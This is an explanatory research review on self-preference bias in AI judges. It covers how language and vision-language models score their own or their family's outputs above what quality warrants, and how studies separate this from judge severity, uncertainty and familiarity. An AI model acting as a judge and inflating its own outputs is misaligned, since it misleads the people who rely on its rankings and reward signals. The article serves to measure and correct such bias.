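# Self-preference bias in vision-language models that judge images

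## What self-preference means when the output is an image

Self-preference bias is the tendency of an AI model to score its own outputs higher, relative to other models' outputs, than their quality warrants. Researchers have documented it mostly in language models that grade text. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, now grade captions, generated images and pictures drawn by code. Sometimes the work they grade comes from the same model or the same company. Self-preference is harder to define for images than for an essay the model wrote itself, because a VLM's "own" picture may be one it drew, one it described to another model that drew it, or one drawn by another model from the same company.

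### How models came to be judges

Using language models to grade answers became common with chat assistants, whose open-ended answers can't be marked against an answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with thousands of human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

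In most judging since then, the judge either scores a single output or picks the better of two. Scoring requires fewer judgments, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But scores can miss small differences, and they shift when the judge is replaced. When the judge picks between two outputs, its choice can depend on their order. When Zheng and colleagues showed an early Claude model pairs of nearly identical answers, it favoured the first one in 75% of cases. The usual fix is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts match.

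For images, VLM judges replaced automatic metrics as well as human raters. CLIP-Score measures how closely an image matches its prompt according to a neural network trained on pictures and captions, and LPIPS measures how similar two images look. Each returns a number without an explanation. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead prompts a VLM with the instruction and the image to write a rationale and then give marks from 0 to 10. One group of marks covers how well the image follows the request, and the other how natural and undistorted it looks. The overall score is the geometric mean of the lowest mark in each group, so one serious failure lowers it sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge, these scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.4, while human raters agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.45.

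Whether a judge scores images one at a time or compares them in pairs matters a lot. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on a benchmark of edited images. The model agreed with human preferences 58.3% of the time when it scored each image alone and 83.7% when it compared them side by side. Comparison also makes bias easier to measure, because a judge that is generous to every image still has to pick one of the two or call a tie.

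### Where VLM judges work now

Benchmarks are the most visible use of vision-language judges. Li and colleagues, for example, rank image-editing models by having Qwen3-VL-32B judge thousands of head-to-head comparisons and converting the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Several of the ranked models are Qwen image editors, so they share a developer with the judge. Such overlap is common and does not by itself prove self-preference bias.

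In a second use, an image generator produces several candidates and a VLM picks the only one the user sees, so its judgment has more direct consequences. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, checked such choices against human ratings on 300 prompts about culturally specific scenes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge barely beat random choice, and it picked the first image shown in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) has a VLM pick from a larger set of 16 images, and compares its pick with one image from a generator trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs. Both the picker and the judge in the experiment were built on Qwen3 language models, so the study repeated its checks with a judge from another family.

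VLM judges also supply the reward used to train some image generators. If a judge favours a quality unrelated to merit, the generator learns to produce more of it, so the bias affects the images themselves as well as model rankings.

### Preference, recognition and severity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe self-preference as a judge rating its own outputs above those of others when human annotators consider them equally good. The second half of that definition is the important part. Without it, "self-preference" would cover every good model that correctly notices it did well. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, carry the idea over to VLMs that judge captions. ("MLLM", for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.)

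Family preference is the same excess given to another model from the judge's developer or model line. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) estimate it separately from self-preference because models with shared architecture or training data may also evaluate in similar ways. The distinction matters more for images than for text because the image generator is often from the judge's family but rarely the judge itself.

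Self-recognition is distinct from self-preference and refers to a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. Panickssery and colleagues measure it by showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote, or by showing it one text and asking whether it wrote it. They use "self" without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. For example, a judge could prefer its own pictures because it rates a certain soft lighting highly and its training also taught it to produce that lighting, yet fail to identify those pictures as its own.

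The last term is severity, which is how strictly a judge scores all images, whoever made them. Severity can differ widely between judges. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), three VLMs judged photographs to which AI models had added weather such as rain and snow. Claude gave an overall score of 0.759, GPT-4o gave 0.722 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.438.

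Severity doesn't seem to be a stable trait of each company's models, so anyone who wants to correct for it has to measure it inside the same experiment. Claude was the most lenient judge of added weather, but in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), where judges check images against a list of statements, it graded more strictly than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge of added weather, but when Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested early VLMs as judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, an earlier Gemini model gave most answers about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2.

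### Why a high score for one's own output is not yet bias

Suppose VLM A and VLM B each produce a set of images, and each then scores both sets out of 100. The table shows three invented outcomes. In all of them judge A gives its own images 80.

| What is going on | Judge | A's images | B's images | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's images are better | A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| | B | 80 | 60 | 20 |
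| Judge A is lenient | A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| | B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Judge A favours its own | A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| | B | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In judge A's row, the first and third cases look identical because A scores its own images 20 points higher than B's images. In the column for A's images, the second and third cases look identical because judge A gives those images 20 points more than judge B does. Telling all three cases apart requires all four scores. Subtracting judge B's gap between the two sets of images from judge A's gap cancels both image quality and judge severity, leaving 0, 0 and 20 for the three cases. This difference is the simplest form of the interaction estimate, which is the extra score a judge gives its own family after accounting for severity and quality.

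The first case happens in practice. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of text transcripts scored from 1 to 5, a Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others. The two outside judges gave Claude models slightly larger leads: 0.39 points from GPT-5.2 and 0.35 from Gemini 3 Pro.

The weather study is an example of the second case, except that the judge was harsher on its relative's images. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65% of the rain scenes made by Google's own image model, while the average across judges was 86.7%, a gap of 0.22. Gemini's general severity explains nearly all of this gap, if the overall scores and acceptance rates share a scale, as they appear to. The mean of the three overall scores given above is 0.64, and Gemini's is about 0.20 lower.

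The third case in the toy table could also have a different explanation. A's images may be 20 points better, with judge A scoring fairly and judge B scoring strictly overall but adding 20 points to its own images. This would produce the same four numbers. When both judges score their own images as well as each other's, the leftover is the sum of their biases, and the four scores can't show how much comes from each judge. Separating the two biases also requires scores from a judge that made none of the images.

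Human raters are the obvious candidates. Spiliopoulou and colleagues build them into a regression, which fits each judge's scores with a formula of this kind (leaving out a general constant, an adjustment for the aspect being scored, and noise):

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's family)

Here δ represents severity, β is how far the judge's scores move when the human score moves, γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and δ and λ are zero. An output that humans rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model made it and 0.65 if the judge made it. The formula assumes that human scores measure quality reasonably well, which is a bigger assumption for pictures than for factual answers.

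A measurement can also use both human raters and outside judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of text judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related generator than humans do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. Subtracting the control judges' excess corrects for preferences that models may share with each other but not with people. If every VLM rates saturated colours higher than humans do, all the judges will overrate a generator that produces them, and a comparison with humans alone could mistake this for self-preference in the judge from the generator's own family.

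### What counts as a model's own image

When a model judges its own text, the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) produced the words and now judge them. For images, only a unified model comes as close to judging its own work. It both interprets and generates images, using some or all of the same weights for each, so the network that judges the picture also produced its pixels or the image tokens that represent them.

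In a more indirect case, the VLM writes a prompt and a separate generator draws the picture. In *T2T-VICL* (2025), Qwen wrote the prompts, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Seedream produced the images, and a VLM-based metric scored the results. If Qwen then judged those images, it might well prefer them, but for their composition or choice of subject, since it supplied the ideas and did not render the images.

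A judge's "own" images can also be those made by another product of the same company, which is how benchmark papers usually use the word. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests image generation from several reference pictures, uses Gemini 3 Pro to judge a set of models that includes Google's Nano Banana models. It repeats the scoring with GPT-5.4 as a check, but this replaces Google's stake with OpenAI's, because it also tests OpenAI's GPT-Image models. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely a company's judge and image generator are related. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes Nano Banana and ChatGPT Images as driven by language models, which suggests that they may have more in common with their companies' judges than the brand.

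Pictures drawn by code come last, and they fit the scale awkwardly. The VLM writes a program, and ordinary software turns the program into an image. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 12 model configurations draw pixel art this way. Each model wrote a Python program, ran it, checked the result and revised the code until it was ready to submit. The model is closer to being the author of such a picture than of one made by a sister product, since it chose every shape and colour. But the judge sees only the rendered picture, which contains none of the text the model wrote. Five of the models in PixelBench could not take images as input, so they checked their drawings as grids of characters and could not have judged the rendered pictures by eye.

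Some judges have no image generator of their own to favour. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide for developers, Claude can interpret images but cannot generate or edit them, which makes it a natural outside judge for contests between image generators. *Draw and Tell* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 this way. In each fresh session, Claude sees one pair of images, with the sides randomised and the models' names withheld, then picks the better image and scores each from 0 to 10. Such a judge is neutral only in the sense that neither image is its own. It can still score harshly or have tastes that happen to suit one generator. It also loses that neutrality when the images are made with code, because Claude can make those too. Willison lists Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as models that can make usable game art entirely by writing programs.

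### Three kinds of thing to judge

A VLM judge may be assessing text about an image, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a chart. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), a typical case, Gemini 3 Pro grades answers about images and other media from three models, one of which is Gemini 2.5. The image is part of the question, but the judge is still grading text. Text judges favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them. The same bias probably persists when the question includes an image.

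Self-preference is much harder to predict for a generated image than for text about an image. The judge usually did not make the image, and nothing in it resembles the judge's own output, which is text. A visual rendered from code is an intermediate case because it began as text, but the judge cannot see that text. The score comparisons below treat the three types of output separately, starting with text about images, so that a solid result about captions is not mistaken for a result about pictures.

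## Controlled experiments on models judging text

Experiments on text judges have used controls that image studies mostly lack. Researchers have trained judges to recognise their own writing, checked answers against a key, and replaced a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to see whether the judge still picks the wrong one. The results conflict on how much self-preference there is and what causes it.

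### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to self-recognition using 1,000 news articles from each of two standard collections, XSUM, where each summary is a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Llama 2 7B, summarised the articles, and the collections supplied human-written summaries. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries.

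The averaging matters because the judges were very sensitive to order. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Llama 2's answers mostly followed position, so its results rest on small differences in the probabilities behind those answers.

With no special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from those written by humans. The models also preferred their own work, but the evidence for bias was indirect because the study had no human quality ratings. Suppose GPT-4 puts a probability of 0.7 on its own summary being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 agreed about the quality, it would put 0.3 on its own, and the two numbers would sum to 1. The actual sums were above 1, so for at least some articles both models preferred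 their own summaries. As with the four scores in the earlier toy example, we can't tell from such a sum which judge is biased.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further) to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and training on one collection carried over to the other. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

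A linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't establish which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. To test whether the fine-tuned models recognised their summaries because those summaries were better, the researchers had judges compare them with summaries by the original models. The judges did not favour the new summaries, giving them an average preference of 0.46, slightly below even. To test whether any fine-tuning might shift preferences, the researchers also trained control models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the ones trained for recognition.

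The control result suggests that recognition training has no peculiar side effect on preference, but the two scores would also be correlated if a third factor affected both. One candidate is confidence, since Panickssery and colleagues report that recognition training made the models more confident in their pairwise judgments. A model that leans slightly towards its own text on both the recognition and preference questions will score higher on both if it becomes surer of its answers. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that it does not fully validate the causal claim.

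Another test, which needed no training, labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that wrongly carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, and for Llama 2, swapping made no clear difference. So being told who wrote a text can sway some judges, but this test does not show whether judges identify the author when there is no label.

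### Familiar text as a rival explanation

Self-preference without self-recognition could arise simply because a judge favours text it finds predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability based on what came before. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the prompt and the earlier tokens) )

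Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 1/10. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. They first measured each judge's bias as the difference between how often it agreed with people who preferred its answer and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. For GPT-4 these rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. In one example, the user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer starts with an explanation that it can't see physical objects and then lists some,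 while GPT-3.5's just lists them. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

The 0.520 figure probably overstates the bias somewhat. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so the remaining 278 likely include a fair number of careless or borderline votes, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with some of those.

The perplexity test grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable one answer was than the other, and compared how often judges and people chose the more predictable one. Most of the judges favoured it, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose an answer about equally often whether they or another model had written it. On this account, self-preference is a by-product of favouring familiar text, since a judge's own text is familiar to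 it.

The perplexity explanation has two gaps. GPT-4 had by far the clearest bias, but its perplexities were not available, so the explanation was never tested on it. And oasst-pythia-12b, an open model, was one of the judges that favored low-perplexity text more than people did, yet it slightly undervalued its own answers, so a preference for familiar text evidently doesn't always lead to self-preference.

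Later evidence partly supports the familiarity account. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged each other's answers in every combination, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so the study measures family preference only. It compared the support each family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. All four families showed a lift from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Qwen and Yi both had a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have shown a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, because that comparison doesn't account for Qwen's better answers.

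The judge assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in text from its own model family as to tokens in other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but stayed statistically significant. They measured familiarity on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so it could account for a larger share of the effect. They also caution that the 61% is the change in a coefficient, which doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

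Familiarity and recognition may not be competing explanations at all, since low perplexity could be the very cue by which a model recognises its text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at both. Their judges worked through rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench each criterion is a test that the program must pass, and on IFEval it is an instruction that software can check, such as "no commas". HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, and there the majority vote of five models stood in for the truth. The measure is a ratio:

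ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes ÷ average share for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is equally lenient with everybody still gets 1. The table gives pooled results for nine open models. To compare outputs with similar perplexity, all outputs were sorted into quarters by how familiar they were to the judge. Only the most familiar quarter is informative, because judges' own outputs rarely fell in the others.

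| Benchmark | Ratio in the most familiar quarter | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

After matching for familiarity, self-preference was still clear on code, but only a tiny amount remained on HealthBench and none on IFEval. Matching by quarters is also coarse, since a judge's own programs may still be the most familiar ones within the most familiar quarter.

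Recognition made a big difference on code, but on IFEval the two ratios are too close to separate statistically. On HealthBench, judges treated their own outputs about the same as other models' when they recognised them, and more strictly when they didn't. It's hard to call that favouritism towards recognised work.

### Checking preference against quality

All of this depends on knowing how good the outputs really are. For open-ended answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as "gold" judges. Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. In the notation of the paper, δ is the true quality gap between two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a gap into a probability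 of winning:

DBG = average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

With no bias the two terms cancel, however good the judge's answers are.

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the Llama model gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Without the gold judges' figure, the gap between the two models' ratings would suggest mild self-preference by one or both.

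The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items and gave the stronger model an overall win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the humans. A three-point error would be as large as many of the DBG scores for large models, which are often only two or three points. It matters much less for small models, whose scores can be far higher, such as 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a single style. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2. Much of that judge's self-preference therefore seems to come from style, and the rest may come from content.

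Gold judges are unnecessary when questions have a right answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). They looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. A model's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it isn't.

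Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on a mathematics pair of this kind, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Larger models generally made this mistake more often than smaller ones.

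This can be consistent with the gold-judgment study, in which larger models were less biased, because the DBG score averages over all answers, while the harmful measure covers only the judge's own mistakes. A strong model makes few mistakes, and those are on problems that fooled it, so it can be very bad at spotting them with little effect on its overall average.

### Uncertain judges and the matched baseline

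A model that got a problem wrong will probably be worse at judging other answers to it. If Qwen calculates 12 when the correct answer is 15, it will choose "12" over "15" no matter who wrote each answer. The 86% could therefore reflect error rather than favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to tell these apart. It works like this:

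1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to an answer key or outside judges.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that reference.
4. Put each of these substitutes in place of the judge's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for it. If there are several substitutes, take the average.
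5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.

In symbols, with s for the probability of a vote, the excess on each question is

Δ = s(own losing answer over reference) − s(substitute losing answer over reference)

The question is equally hard in both comparisons, and both answers should lose, but only the first comparison includes anything the judge wrote. A statistical test then checks whether the average excess is above zero.

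The authors reran four earlier studies this way, including the summary experiments and both quality studies above. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance. The table lists results chosen to show the spread.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over substitutes, in points | Questions |
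|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

(Qwen's 54.1% is lower than the 86% above probably because it averages probabilities, where the earlier figure counts final verdicts.)

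The reduction varied between judges, so the 89.6% figure doesn't mean that every judge is about 90% less biased than previously thought. In mathematics the average reduction was nearly 99%, partly because seven of the eleven judges fell below zero, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points, although on only 20 questions. Self-preference looks much rarer than the earlier measurements suggested, but it can still be large where it remains.

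The bottom two rows fit poorly with the original account. On the tasks where Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones. I don't think this proves that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

GPT-5 labeled the quality of these summaries, there are few items, and the label "worse than the reference" covers anything from slightly worse to much worse. If the substitutes were mostly slightly worse than the reference and GPT-4's own summaries were much worse, an unbiased judge would produce the same negative numbers. The rerun also leaves out the summaries that deserved to win, and it did not repeat the fine-tuning, so it does not explain the linear relationship between recognition and preference.

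Roytburg and colleagues checked the substitutes by using only those with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar overall ability. Both checks gave consistent but noisier results. If some substitutes come from the judge's own family, though, the subtraction removes family preference along with the uncertainty.

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on code and found stronger evidence of self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed, against an average of about 2% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Some of that gap is surely because a strong programmer's bugs are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to pass its own programs as Claude's. Difficulty could still explain this, since one program's failure may be less obvious than another's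 on the same test, but a factor of 5 is a lot to explain that way.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking the judge to reason before it answers, an obvious remedy for uncertainty, reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference on verifiable tasks. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit against the matched baseline, and the Qwen models seemed to get worse. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval.

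### Whether models recognise their own writing at all

The recognition account has a more basic problem if models can't recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then classified every text, one at a time, as its own or not.

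Nine in ten texts came from other models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was lower, at 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the long texts, only four of the ten models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of all guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

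GPT-5's stated reason for attributing one text to Claude was the phrase pattern "not merely X but Y", but the author was Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also ruled out "gpt-5" as the author of another text on the grounds that no such model had been released. Models tended to attribute good writing to the best-known model families.

These results differ from those of Panickssery and colleagues for several reasons, and the biggest is probably the format of the question. A model choosing between two texts only has to judge which is more like its own, but a model shown a single text needs a threshold for saying "mine", and models set that threshold oddly. Panickssery and colleagues also saw this when they showed summaries one at a time. Every model got worse at recognition, and GPT-4 almost never claimed a text, even its own. They could still find a signal in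 GPT-4's probabilities, whereas Bai and colleagues counted the stated answers.

The later study also set a harder task. The earlier models had to distinguish their own text from that of human writers, which was the easiest case for all three, and from that of two other models of quite different ability. The later models had to distinguish theirs from that of nine modern chat models. To name itself as the author, a model must also be able to give its own name, which GPT-5 apparently could not. The earlier models exceeded 90% accuracy only after training for the task, and Bai and colleagues did no such training. They add that companies may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship.

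Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is unlikely to be the main reason for self-preference. That is reasonable if recognition means a model explicitly identifying its own text, but a model might also respond to signs of its own style that it can't report. Their findings also complicate the rubric results. If models credit good writing to particular families, a model's claim that it wrote something may sometimes mostly reflect how good the text seems. A program that appears correct could be one that a judge is more likely both to claim as its own and to pass, in which case recognition would correlate with leniency without causing it.

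### What an image version would need

To replicate these experiments faithfully with images, researchers would ask the same judge two questions about each pair, which image is better and which is its own, and show the pair in both orders. They would need a way to strengthen or weaken the judge's recognition of its own images, along with matched control training. They would also need to measure how familiar each image is to the judge, which is hard when the model assigns probabilities only to words.

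The matched baseline needs images with errors anyone can check, such as four cups when the prompt asked for five. The judge would compare a correct image with a four-cup image from its own model family, and then compare the same correct image with a four-cup image from an unrelated generator. If it prefers the four-cup image equally often in both cases, the most likely explanation is that it can't count the cups.

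## Reasons the text result might or might not carry over to images

A judge could favour a generator's pictures for at least four reasons. The pictures may be familiar to it, it may recognise their style, the generator's training may have included the judge's assessments, or the judge may favour machine-made pictures in general. Each reason predicts a different set of favourites, and the last isn't self-preference. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as image search, so the predictions for judges are largely inference.

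### Familiarity

A text judge assigns a probability to every token it reads, which let researchers test whether judges favour text with low perplexity. An ordinary VLM assigns no probability to a picture, because it converts the picture into vectors, uses them as context and predicts only words. It does assign probabilities to words given the picture. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) averages these over the words of the prompt to check whether a picture matches the prompt, but a picture can match perfectly and still look nothing like what the model would draw.

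Some unified models do have a likelihood for images, because they produce pictures token by token, as they produce sentences. An image tokeniser makes this possible. Its encoder turns each small region of the picture into a vector, and each vector is then swapped for the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The number of that entry is the token. A decoder turns the entries back into pixels. For a picture of N tokens,

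log p(image | prompt) = Σ log p(token i | prompt, tokens 1 to i − 1), summed over i = 1 to N

Perplexity is calculated from this sum as it is for text. If the familiarity account carries over to images, a judge should prefer pictures with low perplexity regardless of their source, and it should not favor its own picture over another with the same perplexity.

Measuring this is harder for images than for text, because tokenising an image discards detail. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out that the likelihood of the tokens therefore can't be converted into a likelihood for the original pixels, and that comparisons between tokenisers need an adjustment. The loss of detail also creates a confound within a single judge. The judge's own picture was generated from codebook entries and may map closely back onto them, while a rival's picture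 may fall between entries, so that the judge receives a slightly degraded copy. The judge's own picture could then get a higher likelihood, and even higher marks for quality, without its content or style being any more familiar to the judge.

The size of this confound seems to vary widely between models. Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, traced pictures to their generators by measuring how close they were to each codebook and how well they survived encoding and decoding. With an encoder retrained for the purpose, the method caught nearly 100% of most generators' pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of others. With the original encoder, which a judge would be using, it still caught at least 99.6% of LlamaGen's pictures, but no more than 22% from any of four other generators (RAR, Taming, VAR and Infinity).

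When a model's own picture is tokenised again, many of its tokens can change. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) decoded 1,000 pictures generated by Taming and tokenised them again. Only 66% of the tokens were unchanged, or 31% if the pictures were first heavily compressed as JPEGs. For text from Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 99.5%. So a judge scoring its own picture is computing the likelihood of a rather different sequence from the one it generated, which could weaken any familiarity effect.

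One control would be to encode and decode every picture with the judge's tokeniser before scoring, and have people rate the resulting copies. All the pictures would then be built from the same codebook, and the human raters would see the same reconstruction errors as the judge. Photographs wouldn't be a neutral baseline, because real and generated pictures tend to use different codebook entries. *D³QE* (2025) uses this difference to detect generated pictures.

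The closest thing to a measured familiarity effect comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They have no image token probabilities to add up, but their error in predicting noise added to a picture gives an approximate likelihood. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) used this error to match pictures with captions, choosing the caption that gave the smallest error. It tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on their own pictures and on each other's, after human annotators had removed the failed ones. All three were less accurate on the others' pictures. The newest, SD3-m, was 33 to 40 percentage points less accurate on tasks involving colours, positions or pairs of objects.

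This is accuracy, not preference, and some of the drop may come from particular models being bad at particular tasks. A judge that read its own pictures better might not rate them higher, because it would give more credit for what was right but also notice more mistakes. When Jeong and colleagues put the failed pictures back in, the models matched their own pictures to the original prompts less often. You wouldn't expect that from a model that favors whatever it drew, but failed pictures may be harder to match with anything.

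### Recognition of a house style

Image generators often have a recognisable style. Jeong and colleagues describe SD3-m's "native" style as glossy and high-resolution, with well-centred objects. A judge could have learned to recognise the style of its own model family from labelled examples on the web, or from being trained to generate images in that style itself. Recognition would cause self-preference only if the judge also scored an image higher because it attributed the image to its own family.

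Altering the style while keeping the quality should then reduce the bias, and a rival that imitated the style should benefit from some of it. But familiarity would predict both results too. A false label, like those in the news-summary experiments, separates the two explanations better because it changes the apparent author without changing the image.

A judge that can't generate images must learn the style of its developer's image generator from examples. It can't have seen any from a generator released after its training ended, so it should be poor at recognizing that generator's images unless they resemble images from its predecessors.

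A model that does draw may still be unable to say what its pictures look like. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. For example, ChatGPT-5 described Harry as holding a wand in one Harry Potter poster, but he holds a sword in the real one.

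The researchers then trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw the faces of 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories fairly reliably. But they did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features, even though the training had changed only the language model at the core of each system.

A judge that can't describe its own pictures from memory may still recognise one on the screen, because recognising a picture is easier than describing it. But the judge is less likely to be reasoning that its own pictures are glossy, this picture is glossy, and so this picture is probably its own. It could still respond to a style it can't describe, though that would be hard to tell apart from familiarity.

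### Shared training

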